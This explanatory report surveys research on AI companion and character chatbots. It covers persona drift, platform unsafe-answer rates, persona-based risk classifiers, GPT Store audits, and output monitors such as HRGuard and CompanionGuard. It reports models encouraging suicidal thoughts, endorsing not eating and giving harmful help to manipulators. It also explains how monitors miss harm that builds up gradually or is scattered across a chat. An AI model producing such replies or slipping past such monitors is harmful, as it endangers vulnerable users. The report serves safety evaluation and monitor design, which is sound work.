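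A user who keeps returning to food and guilt gives the model evidence for a different character. Lu and colleagues observed movement in both directions without assigning any character. They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one chat with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

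The content of the chat matters more than its length. In the data from Lu and colleagues, the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the default. This can still fit the slow accumulation in the formula, because a user's messages tend to resemble one another, so the latest one is also a good guide to the earlier ones. The result also suggests that a change of subject could bring a model back to its default fairly quickly.

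Distance from the default is only a rough measure of danger. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 a role, then asked it an unrelated question followed by a harmful one. When the first reply was near the default, the second was very rarely harmful, and the risk generally rose with distance (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The researchers also limited how far the models could move from the default, which cut harmful replies to prompts with malicious personas by nearly 60% without making the models less capable. A character platform couldn't easily adopt this fix, because harmless pirates and poets are far from the default too.

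Returning to the default does not always make a character safe either. The unsafe questions in *Persistent Personas* were mostly blunt questions about killing someone or buying drugs, which developers have trained assistants to refuse. Replika gave its worst replies to users who described not eating as discipline and asked for encouragement. A default assistant that has learned to be supportive may also give that encouragement. After a hundred rounds of conversation about recipes, a coach like Mira might therefore stop insulting users but still approve of their not eating.

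## How well a description predicts what a character will do

A persona description may predict much of what a character will do, even though it contains nothing about the user or the coming conversation. In the largest test, Wei and colleagues put thousands of harmful questions to characters on 16 platforms. They presented the results in 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference.

### 160,000 answers

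The platforms ranged from Character.AI and JanitorAI, each with more than 100 million visits a month, to Botify AI, with about half a million. On each platform, the researchers tested 100 popular characters and 100 chosen at random from the rest of the default listing, 3,200 characters in all. The 5,000 questions came from SALAD-Bench, a public collection that covers 16 categories of harm, such as fraud, illegal activities and toxic content. The researchers randomly divided the questions into 100 lists and gave each popular character one list of 50. They then reshuffled the questions and did the same with the random characters, so the full set was used twice on each platform.

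The researchers asked each question in a new chat. They asked it twice in a row because some platforms cut long answers short and some characters open with a fixed line whatever the user types. A judge model, a language model that labels replies as safe or unsafe, then rated the combined answer. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 85% of a sample of 500.

On average, the platforms' characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions (the unsafe response rate). Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7% on the same questions, and none reached 25%. This gap can't be attributed entirely to the persona descriptions, because many platforms run their own models, often tuned for role-play and sexual content.

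The platforms did worst on security threats, manipulation and illegal activities, with median failure rates of around 80%. They also did badly on questions about false beliefs and unfair portrayals of groups, at around 60%, where the general models almost never failed. Characters and platforms that are not supposed to produce adult content still failed an average of 46% of the questions in that category. None of the 16 categories is specifically about eating disorders or self-harm, so the study has no rate for either.

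### Which characters are less safe

Scores based on 50 questions would vary by luck even if every character on a platform were equally unsafe. At a true rate of 0.65, the standard deviation from luck alone is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 50), or about 0.07. Wei and colleagues found that luck alone did not explain the variation in scores on any of the 16 platforms, so some characters really are less safe than others.

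To find out which ones, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each character's name, tags, public description and opening scene, and assign traits from a fixed list. They agreed with its labels for 96 of the 100 characters they checked. They then subtracted the platform's overall rate from each character's rate, so a positive number means the character is less safe than is usual on that platform.

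| Trait | Average difference from the platform's rate |
|---|---|
| Villain, criminal or sex worker | more than +0.15 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about +0.13 |
| The user's enemy | +0.08 |
| Dislikes the user | +0.05 |
| The user's friend | −0.04 |
| Physically weak | −0.08 |
| Child | −0.10 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about −0.10 |

Race made no significant difference to the overall score, and male and female characters scored about the same. Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 platforms, significantly so on eight. Adult-mode characters were less safe than ordinary ones on all nine platforms that had both, significantly so on five.

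These differences can't simply be added together, since a villain is often also cruel and may be the user's enemy. They also depend on the questions asked. Doctors and nurses were among the ten safest occupations, but this may only mean that a doctor character is less willing to help with a fraud, so it is weak evidence that the character would give safe medical advice.

### A classifier built on traits

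Wei and colleagues then tried to predict whether a character was unsafe using only its traits, its popularity and whether it was in adult mode. They counted a character as "unsafer" if its unsafe response rate was at least one standard deviation above the mean, and as "safer" if its rate was below the mean. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did best of the six standard algorithms, with an F1 (the combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81. The other five scored between 0.76 and 0.80.

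This is the strongest evidence that persona descriptions carry information about behavior. Words such as "arrogant" and "manipulative" break no rule and wouldn't appear on a blocklist, yet they helped predict whether a character would answer questions about crime. A platform could probably make better predictions, because it has each character's full definition and could train a classifier on the text itself. The researchers had only the public text, reduced to a list of traits.

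The score of 0.81 is still too high an estimate of how well a working filter would perform. The researchers left out every character between the mean and one standard deviation above it, because either label would have been acceptable for them. If the scores follow a bell curve, that removes about a third of all characters, including the hardest to classify. A filter on a real platform would have to pass or block these too.

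A new character has no popularity yet, and popularity was among the more important inputs for the overall prediction, so a filter that runs when someone creates a character would have less information. Wei and colleagues also don't specify whether they used each platform's own mean or a single mean for all 16 platforms. With a single mean, part of the classifier's score could have come from recognizing the kind of character that is common on an unsafe platform.

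The researchers balanced the two classes for training but don't report the mix in the test set. That mix affects what counts as a good F1 score in each category. The best scores ranged from 0.56 for defamation to 0.75 for security threats. On a balanced test set, flagging every character would score 0.67, and the best classifier scored lower than that in nine of the 16 categories.

But these figures may understate how well descriptions predict specific harms. Each character got 50 questions spread over 16 categories, or only about three per category. If one character failed two questions about defamation and another failed none, the difference may be due only to chance, which no classifier can predict. A fair test would ask each character dozens of questions about one kind of harm.

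Even the overall scores are based on answers to single blunt questions in new chats, so they don't measure drift during a conversation. Wei and colleagues suggest multi-turn tests as a next step. A companion that refuses to explain a fraud but praises a user for skipping meals could score as very safe on this benchmark.

### The platform matters more than the character

The average unsafe response rate was just under 0.39 on LoveScape, the safest platform, and 0.80 on Joyland, the least safe. This gap of 0.41 is larger than the 0.23 gap between cruel and humble characters, and much larger than the typical trait effect of 0.10 to 0.15.

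On a platform with the average unsafe-answer rate of 65%, a cruel character would give unsafe answers about 78% of the time and a humble one about 55%. If traits have the same effect everywhere, a humble character on Joyland would give unsafe answers about 70% of the time and a cruel one on LoveScape about 52%, so someone who compared only their descriptions would wrongly pick the cruel character as more dangerous.

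Some of the gap between platforms could come from differences in the characters people create, since an adult platform attracts different creators. But even if every character on Joyland were cruel and every one on LoveScape humble, that would explain only a little over half of the gap. The rest presumably comes from the models, the platforms' own instructions to them and any checks on replies.

A company that filters its own characters has to consider only one platform, but it may change the model. That can change every character's risk at once, even if no one edits a description. A filter that runs only when a creator saves a description would miss this.

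### What custom GPTs advertise and what they do

Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build, allow a more direct comparison between customized chatbots and the underlying model. A builder writes instructions, much like a character's definition, and publishes the GPT in OpenAI's GPT Store with a name and a short description. Both software and people at OpenAI review GPTs before publication.

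Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, audited 782 GPTs found by searching the store for words connected with romance, schoolwork and hacking. OpenAI's rules prohibited GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, as well as academic dishonesty and violations of other people's privacy. For each GPT, GPT-4o read the title and description, wrote five direct requests that might lead to a violation, and judged the answers. A GPT failed if any of its five answers broke the rule, so the failure rate isn't comparable with the unsafe response rates on character platforms.

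Overall, 58.7% of the GPTs failed, including 98.0% of romantic GPTs, about two-thirds of academic ones and 7.4% of those related to cybersecurity. These differences may overstate how well a GPT's advertised purpose predicts its behavior, because the purpose also determined which questions it was asked and which rule applied.

The researchers separated the two influences by sending the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT, which they could do for 688 of the GPTs. In 93% of these cases, plain GPT-4 got the same verdict as the customized version, and the result for GPT-4o was nearly identical.

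| | GPT-4 failed | GPT-4 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT failed | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT passed | 14 | 292 |

Users could get most of the violations from GPT-4 without any customization. Of the 382 custom GPTs that failed, 348 had been given questions on which GPT-4 failed too. Customization made some difference, because the other 34 failed where GPT-4 did not, and only 14 custom GPTs did better than GPT-4. Several romantic GPTs also took on a lover's persona or advertised similar chatbots elsewhere, which GPT-4 did not do.

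A chatbot's innocent stated purpose guarantees little about what it will do. One of the most widely used academic GPTs was described as a tool for searching and summarizing documents, but it wrote an entire university essay when researchers asked for one. A reviewer who read the description would have had no reason to reject it.

The 93% probably understates how much descriptions matter on character platforms. Many GPTs are ordinary ChatGPT with a few extra instructions, while a character's definition can fill pages, and the model is supposed to stay in role. The audit also used single requests, and its judge had been checked against only 40 human labels.

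A description can still be useful if it predicts what users will ask. People open a girlfriend chatbot mainly for romantic conversation, so its description predicts romantic replies even if the model would have given the same replies without it. A diet coach will hear more about skipped meals than a chess teacher will. A platform could use descriptions to decide which characters to watch.

An app's public description may also differ from its instructions. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) compared the two for 42,892 apps built on language models and found inconsistencies in 35.31%. Common reasons were mismatched details and information missing from the description. Of the inconsistent apps, 57.38% contained harmful content. An inconsistency is a warning sign only if harmful content is less common among apps whose descriptions match their instructions.

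### Finding open violations in 755,297 GPTs

Openly harmful text is much easier to find. In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues collected 755,297 GPTs from the GPT Store in 2024. They had GPT-4o mini score each one's name, description and suggested opening messages against a list of prohibited uses. It flagged 3,166 GPTs. Two of the researchers reviewed all of the flagged GPTs and agreed that 2,051 were openly meant for misuse.

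About 65% of the flags were right, even though the confirmed cases made up only 0.27% of the store. The model wrongly flagged about 1,115 of the roughly 753,000 others, or 0.15%. Recall was 0.83 on a labeled sample, but this figure is less certain because the researchers drew the sample only from GPTs with scores of at least 0.5, which excluded any violations the model had scored lower.

Shen and colleagues next sent the builders' own suggested messages to 1,314 of the misused GPTs. When no extra tools were used, GPTs for hate speech answered only 46% of the time, compared with 59% for fraud, 77% for illegal activities and 84% for malware. The underlying model therefore often refuses to serve a harmful purpose that the builder has openly stated.

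The text check also missed GPTs whose builders hid their purpose. When the researchers scanned web links instead, they found 446 GPTs connected to 50 malicious domains. Most of these GPTs posed as legitimate services such as trading platforms. The researchers acknowledge that they had no way to find a GPT that had an innocent description and no suspicious link. They would have had to talk to every GPT in the store, which they estimated would take four to six years with their four accounts.

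### When harmful characters are rare

The check for open violations worked on a large store of GPTs because it almost never flagged one that followed the rules. Predicting behavior from personality traits is much less accurate, and when few characters are harmful, its false alarms outnumber its correct flags.

Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of harmful characters that a filter flags. Specificity is the share of harmless characters that it passes. With a base rate b, the share of flags that are right is

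precision = sensitivity × b / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)].

Wei and colleagues report only F1 scores. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.81, which would give an F1 of 0.81 on a balanced test set. Among 10,000 characters, the results would be as follows.

| Base rate | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 1,881 | 4% |
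| 16% | 1,296 | 1,596 | 45% |
| 50% | 4,050 | 950 | 81% |

The middle row roughly matches the study's definition, since about 16% of a bell curve is more than one standard deviation above the mean. Even 45% is optimistic, because the harmless group here includes the middling characters that the study left out, and the classifier would probably flag a larger share of those.

Assuming a balanced test set may understate the filter's accuracy. If the test set kept the natural mix of about one unsafer character to three safer ones, an F1 of 0.81 would correspond to a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.90 each. Even then, only 8% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 1%. For half of them to be correct at that base rate, a filter with a sensitivity of 0.81 would need a specificity of about 99.2%.

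Nobody knows what share of the characters on a character platform are harmful, and the answer depends on what counts as harmful. Nearly every character would qualify if the standard were a single unsafe answer to 50 hostile questions, but very few might if it were coaching a teenager to starve.

A filter whose flags are wrong 96% of the time shouldn't block characters automatically, but it could help a platform decide which ones to review. In the first row, it flags about a fifth of all characters, including 81 of the 100 harmful ones. A flagged character is about 17 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one. Wei and colleagues suggest using their predictions for specific warnings, search settings and advice to creators, who may not realize how the personality they chose affects a character's answers. A mistake in any of these uses does less harm than a wrongful ban.

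### The least possible error

Better data and larger models could improve on this classifier, but only up to a limit. Let p(D) be the probability that a conversation turns harmful when the persona description is D. This probability averages over everyone who opens the character and everything they might write.

A filter can either pass D or block it. If it passes D, it makes a mistake whenever the conversation turns harmful, which has probability p(D). If it blocks D, it makes a mistake whenever the conversation would have been harmless, which has probability 1 − p(D). The better choice is the one with the smaller probability. Averaged over all conversations, the least possible error of any filter that uses only the description is therefore

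E[min(p(D), 1 − p(D))].

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any filter can achieve using only the description. Suppose p(D), the probability that a conversation turns harmful given description D, is 0.3 for a strict coach. Of 100 conversations, about 30 will turn harmful, so allowing the description produces about 30 mistakes and blocking it produces about 70. Blocking it at random with probability q doesn't help, because the expected error is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest when q is zero. Even a filter that makes the best use of the description would therefore be wrong 30% of the time.

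For a whole platform, the limit depends on how many descriptions are ambiguous. With invented figures for 1,000 conversations, it could look like this:

| Description | Conversations | p(D) | Better choice | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 0.02 | Pass | 16 |
| Ambiguous | 150 | 0.30 | Pass | 45 |
| Openly harmful | 50 | 0.90 | Block | 5 |

The best filter makes only 66 mistakes, an error rate of 6.6%, but it prevents just 45 of the 106 conversations that would have turned harmful without a filter. Most of the remaining harm comes from the ambiguous characters.

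The formula treats a missed harmful conversation and a wrongly blocked harmless one as equally bad. If a miss is *a* times as bad, the filter should block whenever p(D) is greater than 1/(1 + *a*). It should therefore block the ambiguous characters if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful block. Blocking them raises the number of harmful conversations prevented from 45 to 90 and the number of harmless ones lost from 5 to 110. A platform has to choose between these outcomes, since reading the descriptions more carefully won't remove the tradeoff.

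The platform can do better by using information that isn't in the description. Suppose that three-quarters of the strict coach's users have a 10% chance of a harmful conversation and the rest have a 90% chance. The average is still 30%. If the platform could tell from the opening messages which group a user belonged to, it could let the first group continue and stop the second. It would then make about 10 mistakes per 100 conversations instead of 30. Extra information can never raise the lowest achievable error rate, because a check can always ignore it.

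How much a description helps predict a character's behavior depends on how much the risk varies between users of the same character. Juneja and Lomidze's Character.AI experiment suggests that it varies a lot. The two characters kept the same descriptions throughout, but their rate of harmful replies changed with what the simulated user had just said. Among supportive or mirroring replies, 34.6% were harmful after the user expressed a harmful belief, compared with 60.3% after the user announced an intention to do something risky.

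Interviews with users also suggest that a character's description only partly explains how safe the experience is. Deng and colleagues spoke to 16 adults who used role-play companions and found that safety depended on three things: the user's existing depression, loneliness or anxiety; the character's personality; and how the two interacted. A persona filter can assess the character's personality, but the other two can be detected, if at all, only after someone starts to chat.

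## How monitoring of generated replies works

Output monitoring checks what a character has written, so it doesn't have to predict a conversation from a persona description. It still has to interpret the words in context. If Mira, the strict coach, writes, "Good. Don't give in tonight," her reply is useful support for someone quitting smoking but dangerous encouragement for someone who has just skipped dinner.

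### What the monitor reads

A monitor that gets only the reply has to score both of Mira's messages the same. It can catch insults and dangerous instructions, but it will often miss approval, because only the user's message shows what the character is approving of. Checking the user's message and the reply together helps if the user has just mentioned dinner. If the user mentioned it ten messages earlier, the monitor needs the whole conversation.

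The platform also has to decide whose words the monitor should judge. According to *LLaVAShield* (2025), a paper on safeguards for chats with images, Meta's moderation model Llama Guard 4 judges only the last speaker in the text it receives. To judge both sides, the platform has to run the model twice, once with the chat cut off after the user's message and once with the character's reply included.

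A monitor can also pool all the chats with one character. Individual verdicts may be wrong, but the platform can correct the total if it knows how often the monitor errs. If h is the share of the character's chats that are harmful, then

share flagged = sensitivity × h + false-alarm rate × (1 − h).

Suppose the monitor catches 70% of harmful chats, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and flags 3% of Mira's chats in total. Then the share of Mira's chats that are harmful is h = (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01), or about 2.9%. Such estimates need a lot of data. If 1% of a character's chats are harmful, the platform has to check about 300 chats to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful one. The median character in the collection by Kieserman and colleagues had exchanged only 733 messages with all its users, so pooling a character's chats across users works mainly for popular characters.

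### How scores add up

The simplest monitor gives each reply a score between 0 and 1 and acts if any score reaches a threshold, say 0.7. A character whose replies all score 0.3 will never trigger it, even if it spends an hour gently approving of a user's fasting. A running score can catch this. Write r_t for the score of reply number t and S_t for the running score, which starts at zero:

S_t = 0.8 S_(t−1) + r_t.

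Each new reply adds its own score, and the influence of older replies fades by a fifth every time.

| Reply | Its score | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.01 |

With a threshold of 1.0 for the running score, the monitor acts at the fifth reply. If every reply scored r, the running score would approach r / (1 − 0.8), or 5r. A constant score of 0.2 therefore never takes it past 1.0, but a constant score of 0.21 does so at the fourteenth reply. This could cause false alarms in genres such as battle stories, where harmless replies may routinely score a little above 0.2.

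The fading also lets some harm through. If one reply in ten scores 0.6 and the rest score zero, the running score never rises above 0.68. With a factor of 0.95 instead of 0.8, the monitor would act at the third such reply. But harmless replies averaging just over 0.05 would eventually push the running score past the threshold too.

*HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) uses a running score to stop AI assistants from helping users manipulate other people. A language model labels the warning signs in each reply, and each sign adds a fixed number of points, such as 5 for financial grooming and 3 for isolating someone. Protective advice subtracts 1 point and a refusal subtracts 4, but the total can't fall below zero, so a long harmless chat can't offset a harmful reply later. HRGuard multiplies the running score by 0.85 before adding each new reply's points. It replaces a reply with a refusal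 and ends the chat when the reply scores at least 5 points, when the running score reaches 6, or when certain severe signs appear. Three consecutive 3-point replies would produce running scores of 3, 5.55 and 7.72, so the third would be replaced.

Tan and colleagues tested HRGuard on 1,000 scripted five-turn chats with each of eight models. In the half where the user was a manipulator, the models gave harmful help in 79% of chats on average. When HRGuard checked the replies, the rate fell below 1% for seven of the models. For the eighth, Qwen2.5-14B, it stayed at about 80%, which looks more like a technical fault than a series of misjudgments. In the main tests, the researchers also gave HRGuard each user's correct role, which a character platform does not have, and had it skip the chats with victims.

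### What happens after a flag

Once a monitor flags a reply, the platform can withhold it and have the model write another, show a fixed refusal or a helpline, end the chat, or send it to a moderator. Many chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it. A monitor that checks only complete replies must therefore delay the reply or let the user read some of it before the check. A monitor that checks the text as it arrives may cut the reply off mid-sentence, as Character.AI users have complained. A running score adds further delay, and in the example above the user has read four approving replies before the monitor acts.

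In December 2024, days after a second lawsuit, Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and a pop-up with a suicide prevention lifeline, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*. The pop-up would appear "in certain cases" when the company detected language about suicide or self-harm. According to the company's May 2026 Community Guidelines, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Under-18 Restricted AI Model*, the teen model also has "additional and more conservative classifiers" to filter sensitive content out of replies. That implies looser classifiers for adults, but the clause gives no thresholds or error rates. The company had barred users under 18 from open-ended chat six months earlier, so it is unclear what the stricter classifiers still applied to.

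When small classifiers select which texts are sent to a larger model, as at OpenAI, either stage can miss a harmful reply. If the small classifier flags 80% of harmful replies and the larger model detects 90% of those, together they catch 72%.

These descriptions don't show how well the deployed classifiers work. Wei and colleagues tested characters on the live platforms, with whatever checks they ran on replies, and still got unsafe answers to 65% of their harmful questions.

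### CompanionSafe

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) provoked companion characters into harmful replies and trained a monitor on the results. They used 13 categories of harm from earlier research on Replika, including self-harm, verbal abuse, control and manipulation. None is specific to eating disorders, but the self-harm category covers deliberate damage to physical well-being.

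Claude Opus 5 divided the categories into 135 specific behaviors. For each category, GPT-4o wrote 100 user profiles with details such as age, occupation and current problems. It gave each user a suitable companion and a situation likely to provoke one of the behaviors, for a total of 1,300 settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users and pressed for the harmful behavior. Ten models each played the companions, without being told what was being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 then labeled each chat as safe or unsafe and identified the replies at fault.

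| Replies per chat | Unsafe chats, average of ten models | Safest model | Least safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 1.2% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 3.5% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 5.1% | 51.3% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 5.4% | 57.9% |

Longer chats were more often unsafe, but this seems to be mainly because they gave the character more chances to fail. About 4.6% of seven-reply chats became unsafe at the first reply, and the average risk at each later reply, among chats that were still safe, was also about 4.6%. The rate was higher in one-reply chats, at 9.8%, which may be because the simulated user had to raise the dangerous subject at once. First-reply failures made up 16% of the unsafe seven-reply chats, so a monitor that checked only the first reply would have missed the other 84%.

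Liao and colleagues chose the judge by comparing three models' labels with human labels on 390 chats. Claude Sonnet 5 had a kappa of 0.95, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.78 overall, but only 0.11 on chats in which Gemini played the companion. A kappa that low means GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed on roughly one unsafe chat. Comparing only the totals would have missed this, because GPT-4o labeled about seven of those chats unsafe and the annotators about six.

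To train their monitor, CompanionGuard, the researchers cut each unsafe chat off after the first harmful reply and labeled that version unsafe, then cut it off one reply earlier and labeled that version safe, so the model had to learn what the last reply added. They started from Llama Guard 3 and trained it on 16,846 of these examples, which took about half an hour on eight processors. CompanionGuard wrongly flagged 27% of safe examples, compared with 46% for an otherwise identical monitor trained on complete chats.

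They tested the monitors on another 857 examples, of which 528 were unsafe.

| Monitor | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 with the 13 categories | 46.7% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3Guard with its own categories | 54.6% | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard with the 13 categories | 59.6% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0% | 0.78 |
| CompanionGuard | 73.5% | 0.77 |
| Flagging everything | 61.6% | 0.76 |

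The last row is not in the paper but follows from the mix of examples, and it makes the F1 scores much less impressive. CompanionGuard's figures imply that it caught 74% of the unsafe examples and that 81% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. It was clearly better at identifying the kind of harm, with an average F1 across the categories of 0.68, compared with 0.57 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.37 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

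As a monitor, Claude Sonnet 5 matched only 72% of the labels, even though it had produced them itself as the judge. When judging, it was told which behavior the simulated user was trying to provoke, whereas when monitoring it had to watch for all 13 categories at once, as any monitor on a real platform must.

CompanionGuard's false-alarm rate may be lower than 27% on ordinary chats, since most of the safe examples came from chats that turned harmful one reply later. But the monitor did worse on real conversations. On two collections of companion chats, its F1 was 0.42 and 0.59, while flagging every chat would have scored 0.46 and 0.88. It still beat the untrained Llama Guard 3, which scored 0.27 and 0.30.

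### Guard models on other conversations

The collection on which CompanionGuard scored 0.59 comes from *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) and contains 2,123 Replika chats that users had posted on Reddit as screenshots. The researchers had 20 language models classify each chat as one of eight kinds of harm or as harmless. Accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama 3 8B to 86% for GPT-4o, and the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached 83%. Most models had trouble identifying manipulation and often flagged harmless chats.

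From nearly 44,000 snippets, Ren and colleagues kept only chats that at least four of six screening models had called unsafe. Every harmless chat in the final set had therefore been wrongly flagged by most of those models, so the benchmark probably exaggerates false alarms. It also leaves out harmful chats that fewer than four of the models flagged. The annotator revised the labels after seeing the models' answers, which may have made the models look more accurate.

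General guard models also did poorly on the manipulative requests in the HRGuard tests. With no safeguard, four of the models gave harmful help in 36% to 47% of all chats. Llama Guard reduced this to between 23% and 30%, but the rate was still 36% to 45% with ShieldGemma or Qwen3Guard. The guards checked each turn separately, and a request to schedule another message to someone can look harmless on its own.

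In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) formally define harm that builds up over a conversation. It occurs when the conversation as a whole breaks a rule, every single turn scores below the threshold, and a score based on the history exceeds its own threshold. They compared monitors on 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats, each with three user messages. The probability that a monitor scored a random attack higher than a random ordinary chat was 0.997 for a small version of Qwen3Guard, 0.919 for their own monitor and 0.695 for a small version of Llama Guard 3.

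The attacks and the ordinary chats came from different collections, so a monitor might have distinguished them partly by style. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem in an older benchmark. Every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison chat had one, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score.

A model that sees the whole conversation can still miss the connection between warning signs scattered through it. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, worked with three mental health support workers to write everyday chats in which a user mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The user mentioned all five in the 21st message in one version and spread them through the chat in the other. Four of six assistants, including GPT-5.5, met the support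 workers' standards in 26% to 59% of the first kind of chat but only 3% to 6% of the second. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did so in 68% to 97% and 59% to 87%, respectively.

Peart and colleagues tested assistants while they were helping with messages and recipes. A monitor that only looks for distress might do better. Still, most of the assistants failed to act on the earlier messages they had available, so a platform shouldn't assume that giving a monitor a longer input is enough.

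### Clinicians on eating-disorder conversations

Clinicians have mostly assessed chatbots' replies rather than guard models, but their studies are still relevant to monitoring because platforms and researchers use similar language models as judges.

In *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), an eating disorder specialist rated 268 replies from three small open models and judged 44.7% of them safe. Three-quarters of the prompts were designed to include something risky, so this figure doesn't estimate how often replies are safe in ordinary use. When neither the user's situation nor the request was risky, the specialist still judged about 30% of the advice from Llama and Gemma unsafe, and 4% of Qwen's.

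The specialist rated every complete refusal safe. Some replies began with a warning or a recommendation to see an expert, then gave unsafe dietary advice. A monitor that treated a warning as a sign of safety would pass these replies. Counting diet-related words wouldn't solve the problem, since Pucci and colleagues found such words in nearly all replies that gave advice, including replies to ordinary questions.

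In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected 97 questions from a pro-anorexia forum, had three open models answer them, and used Claude to rate the replies for seven kinds of risk. A clinician separately rated some of the same replies and agreed with Claude in 74% of 628 judgments. Claude rated the risk too low in 18% and too high in 7%. It underrated risk most often, in 25% of judgments, when rating whether a reply helped someone hide symptoms.

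A monitor with this bias would miss more harm than its statistics showed. However, the evidence comes from one clinician, who saw only the replies. Claude also saw the questions, so some of the disagreement may reflect different information rather than poor judgment.

The study by Wang and colleagues also suggests that some users might get less protection than others. When they added a short user profile to the same question, the replies were safer for users with a low body mass index than for those with a high one. The gap was about 15 points on a 100-point safety scale for two models and 25 for the third. Replies were also slightly less safe for men and for Black and Asian users. If a monitor has learned the same stereotype, that eating disorders affect thin white women, it will tend to overlook the same users the chatbot does.

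*From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) identifies the seven kinds of risk, based on interviews with 15 experts on eating disorders. They include an excessive focus on the body and general health advice that is wrong for a vulnerable person. A reply can pose either risk without containing a harmful instruction. Winecoff and Klyman note that many classification schemes treat eating disorders as a kind of self-harm. One early industry benchmark explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image, both known risk factors. A monitor that applies its categories correctly can therefore still miss risks that a clinician would notice.

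mpathic, a company that tests chatbots, had licensed clinicians write conversations and trained clinicians score the replies. Eating disorders were the weakest area for every model, according to the technology news site GeekWire. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer versions have since replaced. They often missed risks that users presented as discipline or fitness, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The company discloses in mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini—Avoid Harm* (2026) that it works with several of the laboratories whose models it may evaluate.

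### Testing a character before publication

A platform can test a new character before making it public. A language model chats with the character in the role of various users, a judge model checks the replies for harm, and the platform publishes the character only if few enough replies are harmful. Unlike a description filter, this test can catch a character like the comforting boyfriend, as long as one of the simulated users asks about doctors.

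The share of chats that turn out unsafe depends heavily on which model plays the user. Liao and colleagues tried four models in this role, with the same settings and companions. The share was 5.1% with GPT-4o mini and 18.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a character that passed with one model might easily fail with another. Gemini's safety filter also ended 1.6% of the main study's chats early, possibly including some of the most dangerous ones.

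Simulated users also drift off topic, which is why Wang and colleagues limited their study to single questions. Juneja and Lomidze's message checks can reduce this drift. A fixed script, like the one Peart and colleagues used, keeps every test the same but leaves no way to follow up on an unexpected answer.

Testing can miss rare failures. If 100 test chats with a character produce nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful chats could still be as high as 3%, because a character with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

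The platform would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model. Winecoff and Klyman describe Tessa, a support chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered until 2023. Tessa was supposed to give only prewritten answers, but the technology provider switched it to a generative model without telling the association. Tessa then began giving weight-loss advice, and the association shut it down. Checking the prewritten answers beforehand would not have predicted the generated ones.

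### False alarms in long chats

A small error rate per message becomes a large one per chat. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless replies is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. It would then flag 39% of harmless 100-reply chats at least once. To bring this down to 1%, it could flag only about one harmless reply in 10,000. If the platform waited for two flags before acting, it would act on 9% of these harmless chats instead of 39%, but it would also fail to act on a chat with a single very harmful reply.

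Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a monitor that misclassifies one line of a sword fight will probably misclassify the next. Suppose all the false alarms occurred in 5% of chats, at a rate of one per ten replies. The overall rate would still be 0.5%, but only about 5% of harmless chats would get a flag. Users in those chats would get about ten flags each and could reasonably conclude that the platform had banned their favorite kind of story.

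False alarms can also hurt people who are trying to recover. Winecoff and Klyman cite research in which people whose eating-disorder posts had been removed described losing community and feeling erased. That research was about social media, but a character that suddenly refuses to discuss a difficult meal could have a similar effect.

### Fiction and coded language

Some fiction counts as harm under the monitor's rules. The CompanionSafe definition of physical aggression includes simulated violence, so a duel between two knights could qualify. Deng and colleagues found many cases of ordinary role-play flagged this way. If a platform exempted fiction, a "toxic boyfriend" character who tells the user not to eat would also pass as part of the romance, even if the user really stopped eating.

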